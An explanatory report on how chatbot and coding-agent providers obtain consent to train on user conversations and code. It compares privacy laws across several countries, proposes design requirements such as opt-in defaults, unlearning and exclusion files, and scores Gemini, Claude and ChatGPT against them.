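Under that rule, a chatbot company that charged $8 a month for refusing training might struggle to show that one person's chats are worth anything like $8, because they make almost no difference to a finished model. The company could argue that the average value across all its users is higher, and the regulations allow averages. Either way, it would have to estimate how much the data is worth in dollars.

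### Which Californian rights cover training?

These protections depend on whether a person has a right to refuse. King and colleagues list six rights that companies must give Californians, and most of those rights do little to stop a provider from training its own models.

| Right | Does it cover a provider's own training? |
|---|---|
| Opt out of the sale or sharing of data | No. A sale means giving data to another business for something of value, and sharing means passing it on for targeted advertising |
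| Limit the use of sensitive data | Only partly. There are exceptions for improving a service and for data not used to infer things about a person |
| Delete data | Yes, for stored chats, with exceptions. For a trained model it is uncertain |
| Correct data | Yes, for stored chats. For a trained model it is uncertain |
| Know what the company collects | Yes, but knowing about training doesn't stop it |
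| Equal treatment | Only for someone who has used another right |

Suppose a Californian turns off a switch that controls both chat history and training, and the company hasn't sold her chats or shared them with advertisers. The company can argue that it didn't punish her for using a right under the California Consumer Privacy Act, because she hadn't used one. If it took away her history because she had told it not to sell her data, it clearly couldn't make that argument, since the Act gives her the right to opt out of sales.

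Her best argument relies on the rule that a company must get consent before using data for a purpose that isn't compatible with what people would reasonably expect when they provided it. The rule covers the company's own uses as well as sales. If she saved her chats to find them later and wouldn't have expected training, the company would need her consent, and the ban on bundling expected and incompatible uses would apply to its switch.

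The company would answer that software makers commonly use customers' data to improve their products, and that its privacy policy mentions training. What people could expect depends partly on how clearly the company told them. A policy scattered over six documents, like the one King and colleagues found at OpenAI, would weaken the company's argument, while a plain notice beside the switch would strengthen it. No California authority appears to have decided the question for chatbots.

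California's draft regulations in 2024 would have let people opt out of having their data used to train certain automated systems, but the state's privacy agency removed this right in 2025. The final rules require companies to assess the risks of some training, mainly for systems that make important decisions about people or recognise their faces.

A 2024 amendment helps with deletion by confirming that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of reproducing it, so a company can't assume its trained models are outside the law. The amendment doesn't specify how to delete one person's information from such a model.

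Congress could replace California's rules with weaker ones. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the SECURE Data Act, a House Republican bill that would override related state laws, including 22 states' privacy laws. Companies would need consent for sensitive data, and people could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and some automated profiling. None of these opt-outs would clearly cover a provider training its own models on user data.

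The bill would limit companies to data that is reasonably necessary for the purposes they disclose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that a company could then do almost anything it had listed in a policy few people read. Some Republicans had doubts about consent too. Representative Cliff Bentz said he often scrolls quickly through policies and clicks "yes". In *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, Quinlan (2026) reported in September that experts didn't expect Congress to pass a privacy law in 2026.

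### Can a company refuse or reduce a service elsewhere?

Other countries give different answers when a company withholds a service, or part of one, from people who don't consent.

| Country | May a company refuse or reduce the service? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sometimes, and it may charge a fee if people still have a real choice | Guidance since January 2025, written for advertising |
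| South Korea | No, if it wants more data than the service needs | In force |
| India | Apparently not, because consent must be "unconditional" | Main duties due to start in May 2027; WhatsApp's case apparently still before the Supreme Court |
| Brazil | Sometimes, if it tells people prominently and their consent is still free | In force; Meta may train, with safeguards |

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's wording on free consent after leaving the EU, but its regulator has been more relaxed about fees. In its January 2025 guidance on consent or pay, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers whether the company has too much power over its users, whether the fee is low enough to leave people a real choice, whether both versions provide an equivalent core service, and whether the company presents the options fairly.

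Meta tested this approach in September 2025, when it announced that British users could pay from £2.99 a month to use Facebook and Instagram without advertisements. The ICO welcomed the plan, noting that Meta had roughly halved its originally proposed starting price. The European Commission had fined Meta five months earlier for limiting Europeans to a similar pair of options.

The ICO wrote its guidance for personalised advertising, so a chatbot company could use it only by analogy. A £3-a-month plan that includes chat history without training might well pass. A company with a single switch for both and no paid alternative would find little support in the guidance, because users who refuse training can't get an equivalent service at any price. Providers that rely on legitimate interests rather than consent in Britain would avoid these questions, as they do in the EU.

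South Korea has a simpler rule. Companies must distinguish data they need to provide a service from data they merely want, and ask separately for consent to optional uses. They may not refuse service to someone who declines an optional use. Korean sign-up screens therefore often list several consents, each marked "required" or "optional".

In 2022 Meta told Korean users of Facebook and Instagram to accept a new privacy policy or lose access, but dropped the demand after protests. South Korea's privacy regulator later fined Meta 6.6 million won (about $5,000) for making its services depend on data about people's activity on other websites and apps. The regulator had already fined Google and Meta a total of about 100 billion won for collecting such data for advertising without proper consent, and a Seoul court upheld those fines in January 2025.

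Under the Korean rule, a company that asked for consent to training would normally have to mark it optional, and couldn't deny the chatbot to people who didn't consent. Taking away only their chat history is less clearly forbidden, since they could still use the chatbot. Like Marta, the user could argue that saved history is a service in its own right. Under the regulator's 2025 guidance on generative AI, developers don't always need consent for training, and where they don't, the rule on optional consent has less effect.

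India's best-known dispute began in January 2021, when WhatsApp told users to accept a new policy on sharing data with its parent company, Meta. People who refused would first have lost access to their list of chats, and later their incoming calls and messages. WhatsApp withdrew that plan in May 2021 after widespread objections. In 2023 the Supreme Court told it to publicise its promise not to limit the service for people who hadn't accepted.

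India's competition authority treated the policy as an abuse of WhatsApp's dominance because users had to accept it or stop using the app. In November 2024 it fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million, and banned WhatsApp from sharing data with Meta for advertising for five years. A year later, an appeals tribunal upheld the fine but lifted the ban. It also required WhatsApp to give users a choice about any use of their data that its service doesn't need. Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the Supreme Court, whose judges sharply criticised the policy at a hearing in February 2026. The court doesn't appear to have given a final ruling.

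Competition law helps only against a dominant company, and perhaps no chatbot is as hard to leave in India as WhatsApp. India's new data protection law will apply more broadly. It requires consent to be "unconditional" as well as free, and limits that consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the law's example, a telemedicine app asks for a woman's health data and her phone's contact list. Even if she agrees to both, her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because they aren't needed to treat her.

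The Indian law also has no general equivalent of legitimate interests. It lists certain uses that need no consent, and training a commercial chatbot on private conversations doesn't clearly fit any of them. Once the main duties apply, AI companies may therefore need consent in India where they don't in Europe. The law is less protective of people who withdraw consent, since it makes them bear the consequences. A company could cite this to justify removing features from those users, though it would have to explain why users who never agreed should keep them.

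Brazil relies more on disclosure. Its data protection law requires companies that make a service depend on data processing to tell people so prominently and explain how they can exercise their rights. Consent must still be freely given, so disclosure alone doesn't make every condition valid.

In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. The authority was concerned that Meta lacked a proper legal basis, told people too little, made objecting too difficult and used children's data. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out data from under-18s. Meta relied on legitimate interests and didn't take features away from people who objected, so the authority didn't have to decide whether Meta could do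 that.

The same authority has been stricter about rewards. In January 2025 it stopped the company behind World, a digital identity project, from giving Brazilians cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. It reasoned that payment could distort consent, especially among poor people. Iris scans are sensitive and, unlike passwords, can't be replaced, so the ruling doesn't rule out a cheaper chatbot plan for people who allow training. The decision would be more relevant to a company that offered cash for chats about illness or debt.

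## What would meaningful control over training use require?

Most laws that affect bundled consent limit what companies may do but don't describe a control that would work well for users. The failures of real products suggest fairly exact requirements for one. Each requirement adds engineering work, reduces the data available for training or tries users' patience, and companies have reasonable objections to some of them.

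### Separate choices that cost nothing extra

Users should be able to decide separately whether a company may save their chats, personalise its answers, train on the chats, and have people read them to improve the model. Gemini's old switch failed because it combined most of these choices. Christakis also wants companies to stop using the word "improvement" for everything from usage statistics to safety checks, because a user who refuses "improvement" can't tell what will stop.

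Four independent switches have up to 16 combinations, and engineers have to make sure that every copy of a chat carries the right permissions under each one. Separate switches can also make refusal harder if a company scatters them. Google users who want no training at all have to change the settings for Gemini, Search and their smart speakers separately. Google (2026) explained in August that turning off training on Gemini recordings doesn't turn it off for Gemini for Home. A company should therefore list all its training settings on one page, with a button to refuse all training.

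Users who refuse training should lose only the features that need training on their data. Gemini's old setting fell far short of this. In July 2026, Google's help page listed Google Flights and Google Hotels among the apps that Gemini couldn't use when Keep Activity was off. Gemini uses publicly available information from these services to recommend flights and hotels, so it hardly needed permission to train on a user's chats. A rule could require a company to state publicly what data each withheld feature lacks. The company would then lose a strong incentive for people to agree to training, and probably some data as well.

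Accepting and refusing should take equal effort. Both choices should appear on the same screen in buttons of the same size, and changing either choice later should take the same number of steps. This addresses the failures of Anthropic's 2025 pop-up and OpenAI's web form. It costs almost nothing to build, but fewer people will probably agree to training.

Rating an answer should also never override a user's opt-out, as Christakis recommends. The button could send only the rating, then ask whether the user wants to attach one answer or the whole conversation, with neither selected by default. Engineers would receive fewer complete examples, which matters when a fault appears only after 40 messages, but users who want the fault fixed could still attach the whole conversation.

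### Should training be off until the user agrees?

King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require companies to get users' agreement before training on their chats. They object to businesses getting this protection by default when the public doesn't. They also want companies to keep training off by default for children. Four of the six developers they studied appeared to train on children's chats.

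Opponents of opt-in training can argue that it would make models worse. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures on how many chatbot users would opt in, so the numbers here are invented. If a service has 100 million users, and 90 per cent leave training on under an opt-out but only 10 per cent agree under an opt-in, switching to opt-in cuts the number of contributors from 90 million to 10 million. That would still provide plenty of ordinary questions about cooking and spreadsheets. But if only 20,000 of the users speak a particular language, the company would have about 2,000 contributors in that language.

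The people who agree may also be unrepresentative of users. They might be younger, or more enthusiastic about AI. Microsoft argues that its models serve different regions, languages and cultures better when they learn from more varied conversations. A company can give more weight to chats from groups that rarely volunteer, but counting one nurse's chats ten times doesn't show what nine other nurses would have asked. An opt-out also biases the data, since people with confidential work are more likely to refuse, but the bias is probably smaller if few people do.

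Prompt fatigue is another problem. People have learned to press whatever makes a cookie banner disappear, and they could start treating training questions the same way if every app asks one. A company can limit this by asking once and treating a "no" as lasting. Browsers and phones could also send every service a general refusal. They couldn't send a general agreement, at least in Europe, because consent there has to be specific.

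Opt-in rules may also favour companies that already hold data. An established company keeps the models it trained on years of chats, while a newcomer has to start with chats from users who opt in. Lawmakers could narrow the gap by requiring companies to ask users before using their stored chats in new training runs. Established companies would still keep some of their advantage, because their existing models have already been trained on those chats.

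These drawbacks are real, but training should still be off until the user answers, because including someone by mistake is worse than leaving them out. Their data may never come out of a finished model, whereas someone left out can agree tomorrow, and the company loses only some chats. The best form of opt-in is a plain question with two equal buttons and nothing selected. Such a question can win plenty of agreement, as it did in the German cookie experiment, unlike the hidden setting opponents sometimes have in mind, which hardly anyone would turn on.

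An opt-in alone wouldn't end bundling. A company could leave training off by default and then offer chat history only to people who turn it on. King and colleagues' recommendation doesn't address this, but Christakis's first recommendation is that companies let users keep their full history with training off, without having to accept longer storage.

### Settings that last, and limits on what companies keep

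Users should have a dated record of every change to their training setting, showing whether they, an administrator or the company made it. The record would settle complaints about resets and show that Google, not the user, set Gemini's new training switch. It would take little storage, but people who aren't signed in have no account to keep it in, so the simplest answer is not to train on their chats.

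Companies should notify each user directly at least 30 days before any change that lets the company use more data or keep it longer. Several companies updated their policies while King and colleagues were studying them, so reading the terms once isn't enough. New terms shouldn't apply to old chats unless the user agrees again. More notices mean more emails that people ignore, so companies should send notices only for changes that reduce users' protection. A company may also need to act immediately against an attack and explain afterwards.

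A notice should give bad news as much prominence as good news. The headline of McNeal's report on Gemini's new settings mentions only the training choice, so a user who read only the headline would have missed the longer storage for people with history off.

Agreeing to training shouldn't also extend storage, as it does at Anthropic. Users should also be able to delete copies that reviewers have read. Google doesn't allow this once it has disconnected the copies from the user's account. Instead of disconnecting them, a company could give each copy a random code and keep the list that links codes to accounts in a separate system that reviewers can't access. This would make deletion possible but protect users less than disconnection does, because anyone who obtained both the copies and the list could identify them.

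Christakis also proposes telling users when a person reviews their conversation after an automated system flags it, or giving them a log of such reviews. That would let users check a promise they now have to trust. A notice could also warn someone planning an attack, so the company would sometimes have to delay it until an investigation ends.

King and colleagues want companies to filter personal information out of chats by default. Of the six developers, only Microsoft explicitly said it tried to remove some of this information. Software can find a social security number fairly easily, but it is much worse at detecting that "the only vet in our village has started drinking" identifies someone without naming them. Filtering is worth doing, but it can't replace the right to refuse.

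### Choosing by conversation

An account-wide setting makes people choose the same training permission for a pasta recipe and a cancer diagnosis. Someone with one sensitive conversation may refuse training on hundreds of harmless ones. Temporary chats allow an exception, but only if the user gives up a saved record of the conversation.

A better control would let users mark any conversation "never train" and still keep it in their history. People often don't know at the start that a chat will become sensitive, so the mark should cover earlier messages too. The company would have to wait, perhaps 30 days after the last message, before it copied a chat into a training dataset. The delay would make the data slightly older, but some people who now refuse all training might share most of their chats.

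Christakis's main proposal, which he calls Sealed Mode, goes further for sensitive subjects. A chatbot would have a clearly labelled area for health and wellbeing, for example, with six protections on by default:

- no training on the conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions that the company defines in advance;
- a separate memory that users can see and delete, and that never affects their other chats;
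- no advertisements, and no use of the conversations to choose advertisements elsewhere;
- short storage and quick deletion;
- human access only in exceptional cases, under set criteria that others can check;
- strict limits on which employees can get access, with permanent logs and independent reviews.

Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could remember a patient's medication from one month to the next, which matters because people with long illnesses need continuity as well as privacy. Its weakness is that people have to choose it. Someone who asks for help with a work email may mention halfway through that they are having chemotherapy. The chatbot could offer to move the conversation, but software would first have to recognise the subject. Having a sealed area could also lead companies to treat ordinary chats as less deserving of protection, so those chats would still need a good default.

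Existing privacy controls mostly rely on promises, as Christakis points out. Some newer systems add technical barriers. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute servers so that Apple can't see a user's data and the servers can't retain it after answering a request. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses protected hardware for the same purpose. A chatbot that worked this way could keep memories only by storing them elsewhere, for example encrypted with a key that only the user held. This design would also be hard to combine with Google's practice of keeping chats for two months to look for abuse.

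Someone independent would still have to check that Sealed Mode worked. Christakis considers options from voluntary standards to certification by data protection authorities, without choosing among them. Certification would be slower and more expensive, but a company's own label would leave users relying on another company promise.

### What withdrawal can achieve after training

If Marta, the student in Lisbon, allows training in January and changes her mind in June, the company can easily stop collecting her new chats. It can also keep her old ones out of future training runs, as Anthropic promises to do. How much more it can undo depends on where her data has gone.

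Deleting a user's chats from existing datasets is practical if the company has kept track of them. It needs to find every copy, including backups and versions with names removed. It may also have to find material derived from the chats, such as a reviewer's improved answer or conversations that a model wrote in imitation of them. Keeping such records costs money and has to start before training, because a company that waits until someone withdraws may no longer know which copies were that person's.

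Deleting chats from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them. A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and each training example slightly adjusts many of them, so no particular group of numbers holds Marta's chats. King and colleagues describe isolating the effect of any one piece of training data as practically impossible.

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove that effect. The only sure method for an ordinary model is to retrain it without the data, which is far too expensive whenever someone withdraws. A company could reduce the cost by dividing its data into 100 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. If Marta's chats were all in one part, the company would have to retrain only the model for that part. But 1,000 withdrawals spread at random would almost certainly affect all 100 parts, and models trained on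 a hundredth of the data would be much weaker.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model instead. For example, engineers can train it to get worse at predicting the text they want to remove. This is much cheaper, but it can damage related knowledge, and engineers will find it hard to confirm that the removal worked. A model may stop repeating a passage while still holding traces of it, and researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten material with a little further training. A company can also filter the model's answers so that it doesn't print Marta's address, but this only hides the address and doesn't remove it from the model.

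Other methods have to be in place before training. The Allen Institute for AI has developed models that let data owners decide when the model uses their data. Each owner's data trains a separate module, which the model can run without. This could suit a newspaper with a large archive, but it is much less practical for millions of chatbot users, most of whom have too little text to train a useful module.

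*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person can affect a model, so that there is less to remove later. During training, the company caps the influence of each person's data and adds random noise. In the simplest definition, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is the training method, and S is any set of models that it might produce:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

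A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, Marta's participation can make any outcome at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. If ε is 8, the limit is a factor of nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little. Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes models worse, especially at rare subjects. The guarantee also has to cover all of a person's chats together, because protecting each chat separately would give less protection to someone who mentioned the same illness in 200 of them.

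No major chatbot provider appears to offer to remove an individual's chats from a finished model. For now, a company can honestly promise only to stop collection immediately, delete the data from its datasets by a stated date, and exclude it from every training run that starts afterwards. It should also tell people before they agree that it probably can't undo training already done. Fewer people would agree, but those who did would know what they were agreeing to.

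### What coding agents need as well

Coding agents need a setting that controls what leaves the user's computer, separate from the one that controls training. The Hacker News makes this point about Grok Build, which uploaded users' repositories while the only setting they could find was for training. Developers should be able to choose which folders an agent may read and see a list of everything it has sent, including the size of each upload. If Grok Build had shown users that it had opened no files but uploaded several gigabytes, someone would probably have noticed on the first day.

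Limiting an agent to certain folders can stop it from finding a fault in a shared library elsewhere on the computer. If the tool asks permission for every file, developers will soon approve every request without reading it, so the tool should ask by folder.

A company also shouldn't be able to expand uploads by changing a setting on its server. It should have to release a new version, explain the change and ask for consent again. It should still be able to turn uploads off remotely, as xAI did in July, because that only adds protection.

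#### Exclusion files and secret scanning

Developers need a way to list files that a tool must never send, much as they already tell Git which files to ignore. The harness has to enforce this list before it uploads anything. Telling the model not to send those files isn't enough because a separate part of the tool may upload them, as with Grok Build.

The operating system should block access to private files for every program the agent starts, because an agent that can run commands can get around a block on its file-reading function. If it can't open .env but can run a test that prints the database password, the password will still reach the provider. The list of blocked files also has to apply to search indexes, session logs and old versions in the Git history. Some tests will fail without the blocked files, so developers will have to give them fake passwords.

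*Secret scanning* catches some of what the list misses. The software looks for known formats, such as the fixed opening characters of many access keys, and for long strings that look random. It replaces each match with a placeholder before upload. It will miss an ordinary-looking password such as "summer2024" and sometimes hide a harmless string that the agent needs. Scanning on the provider's server would come too late, since the secret would already have left the computer.

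#### A rule set by the code's owner

The owner of a project should be able to put a rule in the repository that forbids training on its code or uploading certain folders. Every coding tool would read the rule, whoever opened the project. This would help the three friends who share an app, because one friend's setting could no longer permit training on everyone's work. It would also let a freelancer's client set the terms.

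If the project, the user's account and the employer have different rules on training use, the strictest should apply. An owner shouldn't be able to remove protection from the people doing the work, as Workspace administrators can with Google's controls.

A project rule works only if toolmakers agree on a format and respect it. Competing companies may be slow to do so. Someone with permission to edit the repository could also weaken the rule, so tools should warn the other contributors when it changes.

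#### Checking from outside

Traffic inspection can show whether a tool obeys these rules. Arize's *Is your coding agent uploading all your code?* compared five agents as of 15 July 2026, relying mainly on their documentation.

| Agent | Does it send more than the task needs? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Partly, by inspecting traffic |
| Codex | No | Partly, because its client is open source |
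| Cursor | Yes, for its disclosed search index | No |
| GitHub Copilot | No | No |
| Grok Build | Yes, until xAI turned the uploads off | Partly, by inspecting traffic |

Arize doesn't explain why outsiders can't inspect traffic from Cursor or Copilot. It also promotes its own software for recording what coding agents do, so it benefits if developers want such records. A record of the agent's actions might not have revealed the Grok Build uploads, because a separate part of the tool sent them.

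Inspection has limits too. A tool can block connections through a proxy, and a company can change how the tool behaves from one account or day to the next. Testers would need to repeat their checks, preferably with the company's permission. They also can't see what happens to code after it reaches the company.

To check that a company honours refusals, an independent auditor would need access to its storage and training records. The auditor could search the training datasets for sessions from a sample of users who had refused. Audits are expensive and give another organisation access to private code. Developers could try a cheaper test by planting a unique phrase in a project and later checking whether a new model can complete it. Success would be strong evidence of training, but failure would prove little, because models often fail to memorise a phrase they have seen only once.

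### Avoiding the provider's terms

*The Coding Agent Data Deal* proposes ways for developers to gain control without waiting for companies to improve their settings. One is a temporary cloud computer to which developers would upload only the files they needed. The service would erase everything afterwards and leave the session record with them. This would protect the medical record in someone's Documents folder. But if the agent used another company's model, that company would still receive the files the agent read, so the service would also need a promise from the model provider.

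Running the model on the developer's own computer removes that problem. King and colleagues also recommend *open-weight models*, which people can download and run themselves. Running a model locally is the strongest protection against training by a provider, provided the software around the model doesn't upload anything. However, the user has to provide the hardware and may get a less capable model.

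The essay also suggests a consumer cooperative that would buy API access for its members. Individuals could then get the business terms on training, though they would probably pay more than they do for a subscription. The cooperative would also have to handle its members' data responsibly, or they would have the same problem with it that they now have with the AI company.

Such a cooperative could also support the essay's plan for developers to pool and sell their session records. According to the essay, developers might have to use the API to have any bargaining power, since a company has little reason to buy records it already receives through subscriptions. If developers can remove private information first, the plan would put a price on their data, which ordinary bundles never do.

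### How three products measure up

The table scores personal accounts as of early December 2026. It treats Gemini as if Google's new settings had already reached everyone. "Partly" means a product meets a requirement for some users or some data.

| Requirement | Gemini | Claude, including Claude Code | ChatGPT, including Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | Partly: history and training are separate, but human review has no box of its own | Partly: agreeing to training also brings storage for up to five years | Mostly: history, memory and training are separate |
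| No needless loss of features | Unclear for connected apps and remote tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Equal effort and a fair default | No: training starts on for adults who never changed the old setting | Partly: users have to answer, but the 2025 pop-up had training already on | No: training is on until users find the switch |
| Refusal survives feedback | No: feedback can release a day of chats | Partly: feedback data stays for five years | No: one rating can release a conversation |
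| Settings persist | Partly: old refusals carry over, but so do old defaults | No known problem | Partly: OpenAI hasn't explained reported resets |
| Clear notice of changes | Yes, for the November change | Yes, for the 2025 change | Partly: in 2025 the rules were spread over six documents |
| Short storage and limited review | No: reviewed copies last up to three years, even after deletion | Partly: 30 days after deletion without training | Partly: OpenAI may keep deleted chats that it has de-identified |
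| Choice by conversation | Partly: temporary chats lose the saved record | Partly: incognito chats, but no equivalent found for Claude Code | Partly: temporary chats lose the saved record |
| Withdrawal covers old chats | No promise | Yes, for future training | No |
| Control over code uploads | Not scored | Partly: outsiders can inspect the traffic | Partly: outsiders can read the client's code |

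None of the three appears to give users a dated record of their training setting, so none fully meets the persistence requirement. The scores for code are also generous. Inspecting an agent's traffic is useful, but it doesn't give a developer a project-wide rule or a way to delete one session.

Claude does best for users who change their minds about allowing training, because Anthropic excludes their old chats from future training. ChatGPT is better for users who want to allow training without longer storage. Users will differ on which of these protections matters more, so a total score would be misleading.

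The default matters most because it decides what happens to people who never open the settings. None of the three companies passes on this point. Anthropic comes closest because it asks everyone, and it could pass by showing the same question with neither answer selected. OpenAI and Google would have to put the question to their users, many of whom have never seen it.

Gemini has improved the most in the past month but still has the weakest results. Google could improve two of those results without building anything new. It could turn training off by default for everyone whose old setting it copies, and confirm that Gmail and remote tasks will work for people who save their history but refuse training.
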